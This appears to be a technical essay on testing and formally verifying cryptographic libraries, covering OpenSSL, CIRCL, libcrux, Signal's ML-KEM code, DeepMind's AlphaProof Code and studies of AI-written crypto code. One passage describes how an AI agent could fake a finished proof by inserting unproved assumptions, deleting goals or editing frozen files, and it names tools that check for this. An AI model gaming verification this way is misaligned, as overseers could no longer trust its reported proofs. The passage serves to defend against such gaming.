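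Test vectors don't expose nonce reuse because each one comes with its own nonce. The simplest test encrypts the same message twice and checks that the ciphertexts differ. This catches a fixed nonce but misses a counter that resets to zero when the program restarts. A more thorough test replaces the cipher with a version that records every key and nonce pair and raises an error at the first repeat. The tester then has to run the application through restarts, restored backups and parallel connections.

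### Memory errors and misuse

Code can read or write outside its allotted memory and still return the right bytes. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* describes such a fault in the AES code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. On certain processors, the code could read up to 15 bytes outside its input. Reading extra bytes need not change the ciphertext, so a test vector would reveal the fault only if the program crashed. OpenSSL published the flaw in April 2026 and rated its severity low, while AISLE (2026), a security company that reported it, lists a severity score of 9.1.

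AddressSanitizer, a compiler option, adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program at the first bad one it detects. Testers can easily rerun their existing vectors with it switched on. It doesn't add checks to hand-written assembly, where this fault was. For assembly, a tester can put the input at the edge of a forbidden region of memory, so that reading one byte too far causes a crash. *Fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated and often malformed inputs, helps find those that trigger such errors.

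Applications can also misuse a correct cipher. If a payment program encrypts with ChaCha20 but leaves out the Poly1305 tag, an attacker can alter messages without the key. In ASCII, the digits 1 and 9 are the bytes 0x31 and 0x39, so XORing 0x08 into the right ciphertext byte turns a payment of 100 into 900. The ChaCha20 vectors still all pass because they test only the cipher. To catch the mistake, the tester has to alter a message on its way through the whole application and check that the application rejects it.

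### Two studies of AI-written code

For CIPHER, Manolov and colleagues gave seven language models 150 cryptographic programming tasks in Python. They wrote three versions of each task. The neutral version asked for production-ready code, the secure version listed good practices to follow, and the insecure version suggested a shortcut, such as switching off certificate checks. Each model answered all 450 prompts five times, and GPT-4o examined the answers for 58 types of flaw. The share of answers with at least one flaw was:

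| Model | Insecure prompt | Neutral prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65% | 74% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 63% | 54% | 51% |
| All seven models | 77% | 74% | 72% |

The secure prompts often removed the flaw they named but left others in place. Authentication failures were the most common flaw overall, and misuse of keys and nonces was also frequent.

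Vectors would have caught few of these flaws. Of the 21 types that Manolov and colleagues define in detail, negative tests could expose about four: skipping signature checks, skipping tag checks, accepting any certificate, and agreeing to an outdated protocol. A known-answer test could also catch code that used MD5, a broken hash function, where the task required SHA-256. But if the task leaves the choice of algorithm to the programmer, there is no expected value to compare. Most of the other types, such as hard-coded keys and timing leaks, don't change what the cipher computes.

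A single flaw of any type counts against a program, so one that can't switch to another signature algorithm scores as badly as one with its key in the source code. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the code an attacker could exploit. Nobody ran the programs to look for flaws. The small Qwen model may have done best partly because simpler code gave the judge less to criticise. Experts checked 210 answers and found GPT-4o about 86% accurate. The seven models produced 15,750 answers, so this sample is about 1.3% of the total. Manolov and colleagues give 9.33%, which is its share of one model's 2,250 answers.

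*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* covers 240 programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder. The researchers asked each model for programs that encrypted and decrypted data with existing libraries for AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. They used four prompts and took ten samples for each combination of model, algorithm and prompt. Only 56 programs compiled. When the prompt asked the models to answer security questions before writing the code, four of 60 programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 for a plain request.

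Of the 56 programs, one used the same nonce for two encryptions and another contained a hard-coded key. Known-answer tests of the cipher would have missed both. The study reports that 57% of the compiled programs were vulnerable, mainly because of a milder fault. Thirty-two programs called a function such as `unwrap`, which stops the whole program if a cryptographic operation fails. A negative test that supplies an altered ciphertext could catch this wherever a program decrypts, because the program would crash instead of returning an ordinary error.

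The researchers also set the models' temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers to the same prompt nearly identical, so ten samples are not ten independent attempts. Their count of calls to invented functions may be too high. It includes `generate_nonce`, which their own security prompt recommends and which the program with the repeated nonce calls successfully. Some of the programs counted may only have lacked an import line. The researchers' analysis tool, however, may have missed some flaws, since it missed four of 18 known flaws in a separate test.

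Newer models have replaced all the models in both studies, and current ones may do better or worse. Hansen's experiment with Claude dates from March 2026, but it is a single case and he doesn't name the version. People make the same mistakes too. The Rust study cites an examination of 11,748 Android applications, which found that 88% misused at least one cryptographic function. That figure counts whole applications rather than short programs, so it doesn't show whether people or AI systems make more mistakes.

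### Seven bugs in CIRCL

AI systems have also found faults in established libraries. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes seven in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptographic library. CIRCL's ML-KEM code had passed all the Crucible tests that counted, but these bugs were in other algorithms. Claude Opus 4.6 found five of them, GPT-5.3 found one, and zkSecurity's own AI tool found the last. The company's staff checked each finding before reporting it, and Cloudflare has fixed all seven. Each could have failed a test that somebody had designed for it:

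| Mistake | Cloudflare's rating | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold RSA: powers rounded when they became large | Low | Known-answer test with a large group |
| Threshold RSA: wrong order of multiplication and division, and overflow | Medium | Known-answer test with shares 1, 3 and 5 |
| HPKE, a public-key encryption scheme: no error when a required shared secret was missing | Medium | Negative test without the secret |
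| BLS signatures: repeated messages accepted | High | Negative test with two identical messages |
| Equality proof: the prover chose the security level | Low | Negative test with a forged proof |
| Equality proof: a minus sign ignored | Low | Negative test with a number negated |
| Attribute-based encryption: a secret split wrongly | Critical | Test of the internal shares |

*Threshold RSA* splits a private key into shares so that, for example, any three of five people can sign together. To combine shares 1, 3 and 5, the code has to calculate 120 × 15 / 8 = 225. CIRCL divided 15 by 8 first, rounded down to 1, and got 120. With shares 1, 2 and 3, every division is exact, so a test that used only those shares would have passed.

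The forged input is harder to think of for the equality proofs. Such a proof should convince a verifier that two pairs of numbers share the same secret exponent. The difficulty of cheating depends on the length in bits of the verifier's challenge, but CIRCL read that length from the proof itself. A cheat could set it to one bit and guess the challenge correctly half the time. Once someone has noticed this, the forged proof makes a good negative test.

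An ordinary test would probably have missed the critical bug in CIRCL's *attribute-based encryption*, which lets a sender encrypt a file for, for example, anyone who works in finance and is based in the USA. The code should split a secret into two shares, one for each condition. If the secret is 10 and the random number is 3, the shares should be 3 and 7. CIRCL's code produced 10 and 0. These still add up to 10, so authorised users could decrypt and a round-trip test would pass, but the first share was the secret itself. CIRCL also wrapped every policy in an extra AND whose first condition every user met, so anyone with a key could decrypt any message. The library's normal decryption function might still have refused an unauthorised user, but an attacker could have written one that didn't.

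zkSecurity sells AI audits, and its account doesn't say how many of the findings for CIRCL were false. Its scans of more than 200 projects produced over a thousand candidates, and checking them had become the main bottleneck. The AI systems also judged severity poorly, disagreeing with Cloudflare on five of the seven bugs. Cloudflare's ratings reflect the risk to its own services, however, so some bugs could be more serious for other users.

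### The OpenSSL flaws of January 2026

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL disclosed twelve flaws, one rated high severity, one moderate and ten low. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE's claim that its AI system discovered all of them. OpenSSL credits the company's researchers by name but doesn't say what tools they used. According to *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026), someone from another organisation independently reported one of the flaws a month after AISLE.

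One of the flaws, which AISLE describes as a "silent truncation bug" affecting ML-DSA, was in a command-line tool, `openssl dgst`, and not in OpenSSL's computation of ML-DSA. It also affected two older signature algorithms, Ed25519 and Ed448. All three needed the whole file at once, but the tool read only the first 16 MB, ignored the rest and reported success.

If somebody signed a 20 MB file with this tool, an attacker could change the last 4 MB. A recipient who verified the signature with the same tool would see no error, because it would ignore the same 4 MB. Software that passed the whole file to the OpenSSL library would reject the signature, even for the unaltered file. The ML-DSA test vectors could all pass, because the algorithm was correct. A tester could have found the fault without an expected value by signing a 20 MB file with the tool, changing the last byte and checking whether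 verification failed.

Another flaw, in OCB, a way of using AES to encrypt and authenticate data in 16-byte blocks, left the end of a message unencrypted. On processors with special AES instructions, a low-level function handled the whole blocks correctly but returned to the start of the message instead of moving on to the remaining bytes. With a 40-byte message, the last 8 bytes stayed readable, and an attacker could change them without detection. A known-answer test with a 40-byte message would have exposed this, but only if it called the low-level function directly, because OpenSSL's usual interface splits the message in a way that avoids the fault.

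The other ten flaws did not involve a wrong cryptographic result:

| Type of flaw | Number | Would a better vector have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the data left unsigned or unencrypted | 2 | Yes, with the right length and the right function or tool |
| Memory error or crash on malformed or unexpected input | 8 | Possibly, but fuzzing with memory checks is more practical |
| Excessive memory use, or a memory error in output buffering | 2 | No, these need tests of resource limits and buffering |

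The high-severity flaw belongs to the second row. Encrypted messages in a format called CMS can include a nonce, and OpenSSL copied it into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length. An attacker could send an oversized nonce and overwrite nearby memory before OpenSSL checked whether the message was genuine. A vector with a very long nonce could have triggered the error, but only if someone had thought to test the message format as well as the cipher. None of the twelve flaws affected the parts of OpenSSL validated under FIPS 140-3 or its predecessor.

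### The GnuPG dispute

Hansen, who had no official role in developing GnuPG, started a thread in March 2026 that turned into an argument about whether tests can justify using AI-written code. After his experiments, he expected AI systems to become useful for finding bugs but opposed letting them write "even one line of code" in GnuPG.

Hakun_the_eril (2026) disagreed, arguing that AI tools are valuable to people who can't program because of neurological conditions. He would accept AI-written code if it followed coding standards, was well documented, and passed the Wycheproof vectors and fuzzing with memory checks. He also wanted people to check the important and sensitive functions, and pointed out that nobody writes perfect code. He didn't offer any code, so the argument was about what evidence a future contributor should provide.

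Hansen replied from his experience writing cryptographic algorithms that passing test vectors did not give him much faith in an implementation. Coding-standard checks didn't impress him either, because Claude's faulty password generator had passed one. He wanted to welcome programmers with disabilities without lowering the standard for the code. Davis (2026) agreed and added that GnuPG needs careful development more than fast development.

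Hakun_the_eril then conceded that people should write and review the ciphers, but thought AI could help with everything else. Bachmeyer (2026) rejected this distinction because any code that runs in the same process as the keys is just as sensitive. Hansen agreed with him.

Hansen is right about vectors, but Hakun_the_eril had asked for much more. Fuzzing with memory checks could have found many of the OpenSSL flaws, but it would not have revealed the predictable password generator. Only his last requirement, a human check, would be likely to catch that. The OpenSSL flaws also support Bachmeyer's argument, since the most serious one was in code that reads messages, outside the cipher.

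The case for banning AI-written code altogether is weaker. Several of the flaws affected OpenSSL 1.0.2, which came out in 2015, so people almost certainly wrote that code. Claude also found bugs in Hansen's own program. AISLE says that OpenSSL has accepted fixes produced by AISLE's AI system, which is a different approach from the one Hansen wants for GnuPG.

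## Formal proof as a second check

Test vectors check code on a sample of inputs, whereas *formal verification* can cover all of them. Someone writes a *specification*, which states in a mathematical language what the code must compute, and a program called a *proof checker* confirms every step of a proof that the code always computes it. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes work on the cryptographic library behind Windows. It says that this kind of proof, called a functional-correctness proof, covers "all inputs that satisfy the stated preconditions".

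The constant-time subtraction modulo 17 is small enough to prove correct by hand. It keeps whichever of a − b and a − b + 17 lies between 0 and 16, and its precondition is that a and b lie in that range too. There are two cases:

- If a ≥ b, the code returns a − b, which is in the right range.
- If a < b, the code returns a − b + 17, which is between 1 and 16 and equals a − b modulo 17.

If the code adds 16 by mistake, the proof of the second case fails, whatever inputs the tests used. The same kind of reasoning covers the rare carries in 256-bit arithmetic. The proof doesn't cover a = 20, because that value breaks the precondition.

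### What a proof takes for granted

A proof is only as reliable as its specification and its proof checker. Many proof tools can't read ordinary program code, so another program has to translate it, and a mistake in the translation means the proof is about different code. The compiler, the processor and any unverified code around the verified part also have to work correctly.

The bugs found in HACL*, a verified library whose code Firefox and Linux use, give some idea of where errors get past formal proof. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the library's developers wrote 245,000 lines in the proof language F*, from which their tools generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C connect the library to particular platforms. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs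 in the small unverified part, for example in how it handled byte order. Bhargavan isn't neutral, since he helped build HACL*, but he is admitting to its bugs.

### Thirteen faults in libcrux and hpke-rs

Bhargavan works at Cryspen, which develops the Rust libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a much more critical study of these libraries, describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification, eleven of them new. Kobeissi places nine in unverified code and four in verified specification and proof code. He is from Symbolic Software, the company behind Crucible and Kyber-K2SO.

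Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) and its *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) (CE Labs is the company's name for Cryspen) give the details of most of the nine. A suitable test could have exposed nearly all of them:

| Fault in unverified code | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Wrong SHA-3 output on some ARM processors | Known-answer test on such a processor |
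| Different byte order on different processors | Saving data on one type and loading it on another |
| ML-DSA verifier: limit on signature values too high | Negative test just above the correct limit |
| ML-DSA verifier: a count checked one step too late | Negative test with an oversized last count |
| Ed25519 key generation: five bits of the random seed fixed | Known-answer test with supplied random bytes |
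| ECDSA verifier: both s and n − s accepted | Negative test, if the application forbids the second form |
| Key-exchange protocol: crash on a malformed ciphertext | Negative test with an altered ciphertext |
| HPKE: all-zero shared secret accepted | Negative test with a public key that produces one |
| HPKE: message counter returns to zero after 2³² messages | Test that starts the counter near its limit |

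The faults differ in seriousness. Repeating nonces is dangerous, but the HPKE counter can do so only after 4.3 billion messages in one session. The ECDSA entry is hardly a fault for general use, since Wycheproof marks the second form valid, but Bitcoin forbids that form.

In ML-DSA-65, the numbers in one part of a signature can range from −524,288 to 524,288, and the verifier must reject the signature if any of them has an absolute value of 524,092 or more. A programmer had doubled one constant in libcrux, which raised this limit to 1,048,380. The numbers can never be that large, so the check never rejected anything. Tests with valid signatures still passed because correct signers never produce the forbidden values. A dishonest signer could have made signatures that libcrux accepted and other libraries refused. Cryspen merged fixes for both ML-DSA faults on 4 March 2026.

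The other four findings are errors in the mathematics that the proofs depend on:

- The specification of ML-KEM used the wrong constant when expanding compressed numbers.
- The specification of ML-KEM encryption left out one inverse number-theoretic transform.
- A statement in a proof claimed that 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.
- A model of a processor's multiplication instruction ignored the second number and squared the first, so that 3 × 5 gave 9.

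None of the four errors made the running code compute a wrong answer, so "vulnerability" is a strong word for them. The blogger bshastry had also compared libcrux's ML-KEM with other implementations in about 10 million runs and found no disagreement. The errors matter because they undermine the proofs. Code proved to match the faulty ML-KEM specification would have been wrong.

### The byte-order fault in Signal

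One of the nine faults affected Signal, the messaging app. Signal's *ratchet* keeps changing the encryption keys during a conversation, and its post-quantum part uses ML-KEM-768 from libcrux. A copy of Signal's code in Docs.rs' *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5* splits encapsulation into two steps:

1. Bob's program receives a 64-byte header. From this it computes the shared secret, the first 960 bytes of the ciphertext and 2,080 bytes of working data, which it keeps for later.
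2. When the remaining 1,152 bytes of Alice's public key are available, the program loads the working data and computes the last 128 bytes of the ciphertext.

The working data's length matches that of 1,024 two-byte numbers plus a 32-byte message. A program can store a two-byte number with either byte first, so 1 may be 00 01 or 01 00. Code that reads the bytes in the wrong order gets 256. libcrux has separate versions of its code, called *backends*, for different processors, and they handled byte order inconsistently. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, which summarises Kobeissi's study, the inconsistency affected this two-step interface, and users on several operating systems had decryption failures until the developers fixed it.

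Implicit rejection makes such a fault hard to recognise. Bob already has the shared secret from step 1, but the misread numbers corrupt the end of the ciphertext, so Alice's program returns a different secret without reporting an error. The first visible sign is a message she can't decrypt.

Ordinary known-answer tests on the affected hardware would probably not have caught this byte-order problem. NIST's vectors test encapsulation as a single operation, with no saved working data. A test that ran a vector through both steps would pass on every machine as long as each backend read the bytes in the same order it wrote them. The only test in Signal's file is a round trip on one machine, which has the same weakness. A better test would save the working data on one type of processor and load it on another, or compare all 2,080 bytes with a stored value on each type. NIST can't supply that value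 because the ML-KEM standard doesn't define the working data, so the developers have to specify the format themselves.

Signal's file also contains conditions for the proof tool. The condition for step 2 requires only that the result be 128 bytes long, so a spoiled ciphertext meets it.

The wrong SHA-3 output is different because any known-answer test on the affected hardware would have caught it. Valsorda reported it in November 2025 after the same seed gave different ML-DSA keys on an ARM server and an Apple computer. The fault was in fallback code for processors that lack a certain SHA-3 instruction. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) lists wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures among the consequences. Bhargavan, who wrote the code, explains that the newer ARM machines he tested on never ran it.

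### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan's article appeared on 12 February 2026, a week after the first findings. He agrees with Kobeissi that bugs are concentrated in unverified code and that verified libraries still need testing. Cryspen runs standard test vectors, including Wycheproof's, but only on a few mainstream platforms. He stresses that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, which the code repository lists.

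The two sides disagree on three points. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* responded by citing the first three of the specification and proof errors. Each side has a case on this point, because the code was right but the mathematics was wrong. A user who relies on the word "verified" needs both to be right.

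Bhargavan and Symbolic Software also disagree about whether Cryspen checked its proofs. Bhargavan says every change must pass a new verification of all the code. F* lets developers *admit* a module, which means accepting its proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software quotes a build file that admits slow modules by default, including the one with the false claim about 12-bit numbers. It says no automated check in the repository turns this off. The file is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's description.

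The last dispute is about how Cryspen advertises its ML-KEM code, which its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* calls "formally verified". The more careful description in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) applies that term to the portable code and the code for Intel processors, but not to the ARM version. The fiercely critical blog flyingpenguin counts checked proofs for only 58.4% of Cryspen's delivered ML-KEM code. Bhargavan said Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation.

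Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code. However, Amazon states that its proofs cover only parts of the library. It also checks the proofs after every change and records what it has verified on each platform. Any project could adopt these practices.

More faults in libcrux were found later. GitLab's *GHSA-q29p-9pfr-j652* (2026) describes one in which the code dropped the first block of SHAKE output whenever a program asked certain functions for more than one block. A known-answer test with 169 bytes of SHAKE128 output would have exposed this fault. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0212* (2026) describes ARM assembly that should have compared an 8-bit value but compared 32 bits, 24 of them unspecified, so a test could pass in one environment and fail in another.

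### Gaps in the translation

Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate Rust into F*. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined its 35 stages and found three ways in which a proof can cover less than it seems to:

- The translation changes the meaning of the code.
- The proof relies on an operation about which it assumes almost nothing, so nobody has shown that the operation works.
- The programmer inserts an unproved statement, and the proof tool treats it as a fact.

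He wrote five deliberately flawed programs for ML-DSA, ML-KEM, Ed25519 and ChaCha20. Each compiled, passed its functional tests and went through the translation without a warning. They are demonstrations, not bugs from real products, but they matter if the implementer is an AI system under pressure to produce a finished proof. Unproved statements also have legitimate uses. A command in Signal's file makes the tool assume that step 1 of encapsulation succeeds, with a comment that it could fail only if a size were wrong. An agent could use the same command to assume what it was supposed to prove.

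AI systems now write a large share of such proofs. In Microsoft's SymCrypt project, agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of Lean, a language with its own proof checker. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that its tool, CryptoProver, completed a full functional verification in 11.4 hours for $466.99, once it had the contracts (statements of what the functions must do) and a trusted library.

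CryptoProver's safeguards resemble those for protecting test vectors. The tool checks that the agent hasn't removed the statements to be proved, edited frozen files or recovered an old proof from the project history. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) adds an audit of the axioms behind each proof, which would reveal an inserted assumption. Neither safeguard can establish whether the original statement was the right one to prove.

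### AlphaProof Code

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified central parts of the Signal protocol with a system called AlphaProof Code. The work took four weeks, while similar earlier projects took years. However, the team had a head start from Signal Shot, a public project that had already verified smaller portions of the code (Infobae, *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado*, 2026).

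The researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the specifications covered PQXDH, which sets up a conversation, and the Triple Ratchet, which then changes the keys. The properties include confidentiality, authentication and protection of messages sent before and after an attacker temporarily obtains a device's keys.

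The proof is about libsignal, Signal's own library, after compilation for 64-bit ARM processors under Linux. Because it works on the compiled program (the *binary*), it doesn't depend on the compiler or any translation from Rust being correct. It needs an accurate model of the processor's instructions and of how Linux runs a program. With a mistake in that model, like the multiplication that squared its first number, the proof would not apply to real processors.

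According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million to connect it to the binary. Lean checks these automatically, but people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, or 0.4% of the total. The agents marked 1% of the codebase for human review. If that refers to the Lean code, it comes to about 65,000 lines, which is a lot to read carefully in four weeks.

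The work found no new vulnerabilities. To check that the method could detect faults, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved the altered version insecure in both cases. The Indian Express reports only that older versions could not be verified. That is weaker evidence, because a failed search for a proof may only mean that the agents weren't good enough. The test was still small, covering only two bugs that the team already knew about.

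The proof doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app or other platforms, and it assumes that the low-level cryptographic components are correct, so Tom's Hardware overstates the result by calling it a "complete formal proof". The proof would probably not catch a faulty SHA-3 function, for instance, so the components still need proofs or test vectors of their own. Google has not disclosed what the project cost.

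The DeepMind researchers spent most of their effort on the specifications. As they put it, "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Swarat Chaudhuri, a team member, told Wired that he didn't want a "vibe world where AI is generating the goals and AI is generating the proofs".

### Running the specification on test vectors

A proof checks code against a specification, which can be wrong just as the expected value in a known-answer test can. Suppose an AI system believes that the last rotation in ChaCha20's quarter round is by 8 bits instead of 7, and writes both the code and the specification that way. A valid proof will then show that the code meets the specification for all 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, even though both contain the same error.

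Many specifications can run as programs, though slowly, so a tester can check them against test vectors too. On the inputs in RFC 8439, one such specification gives 9639f19d where the RFC has cb1cf8ce. Testing the specification and proving the code against it work well together because a specification is usually short and free of optimisations, so a misreading tends to affect many inputs and a few vectors will expose it. The proof then covers the optimised code, where the rare carry faults occur.

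The wrong constant in libcrux's ML-KEM specification shows what such a test would find. To save space, ML-KEM rounds numbers modulo 3,329 to d bits and later expands them again. The standard expands a d-bit number y to 3,329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division correctly, a program adds half the divisor first, which here is 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 (rounded down) and belongs in the opposite operation:

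| d | y | libcrux specification | ML-KEM standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Symbolic Software, which published the first four rows with other examples, states that the two disagree on every input for every d that ML-KEM uses. But in the last row, where d = 11, the results differ for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, so a tester who tried a single value would probably have missed the error.

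A NIST encapsulation vector would also have exposed both errors, if the tester had compared the ciphertext and not only the shared secret. Encryption expands each bit of the message with d = 1, and an error of 832 there changes the ciphertext. The missing inverse transform changes it too. Both errors had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024.

If the constant had been wrong only for d = 11, whole-operation vectors would probably have missed it, because ML-KEM uses that expansion only in decryption, which tolerates small errors. To find the error, the tester would have needed to check intermediate values or compare the outputs for all 2,048 inputs with the formula in the standard.

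Specifications need negative tests as well. If an ECDSA specification leaves out the range check on r and s, a proof will confirm that code without the check is correct. Running the specification on Wycheproof's vector with r = 0 and s = 0 may reveal the omission, if the specification handles division by zero in the way that makes the forgery work. The tester can check the processor model by running the same instruction on a real chip and comparing the results. Multiplying 3 by 5 would have been enough to reveal the error.

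Test vectors can't check a property such as confidentiality, because it has no output to compare. The tester can instead break the code on purpose, as DeepMind's researchers did with the two old bugs, and check that the proof fails. If the agents can still prove that a program is secure after the tester has changed it to send its keys in plain text, the specification is too weak.
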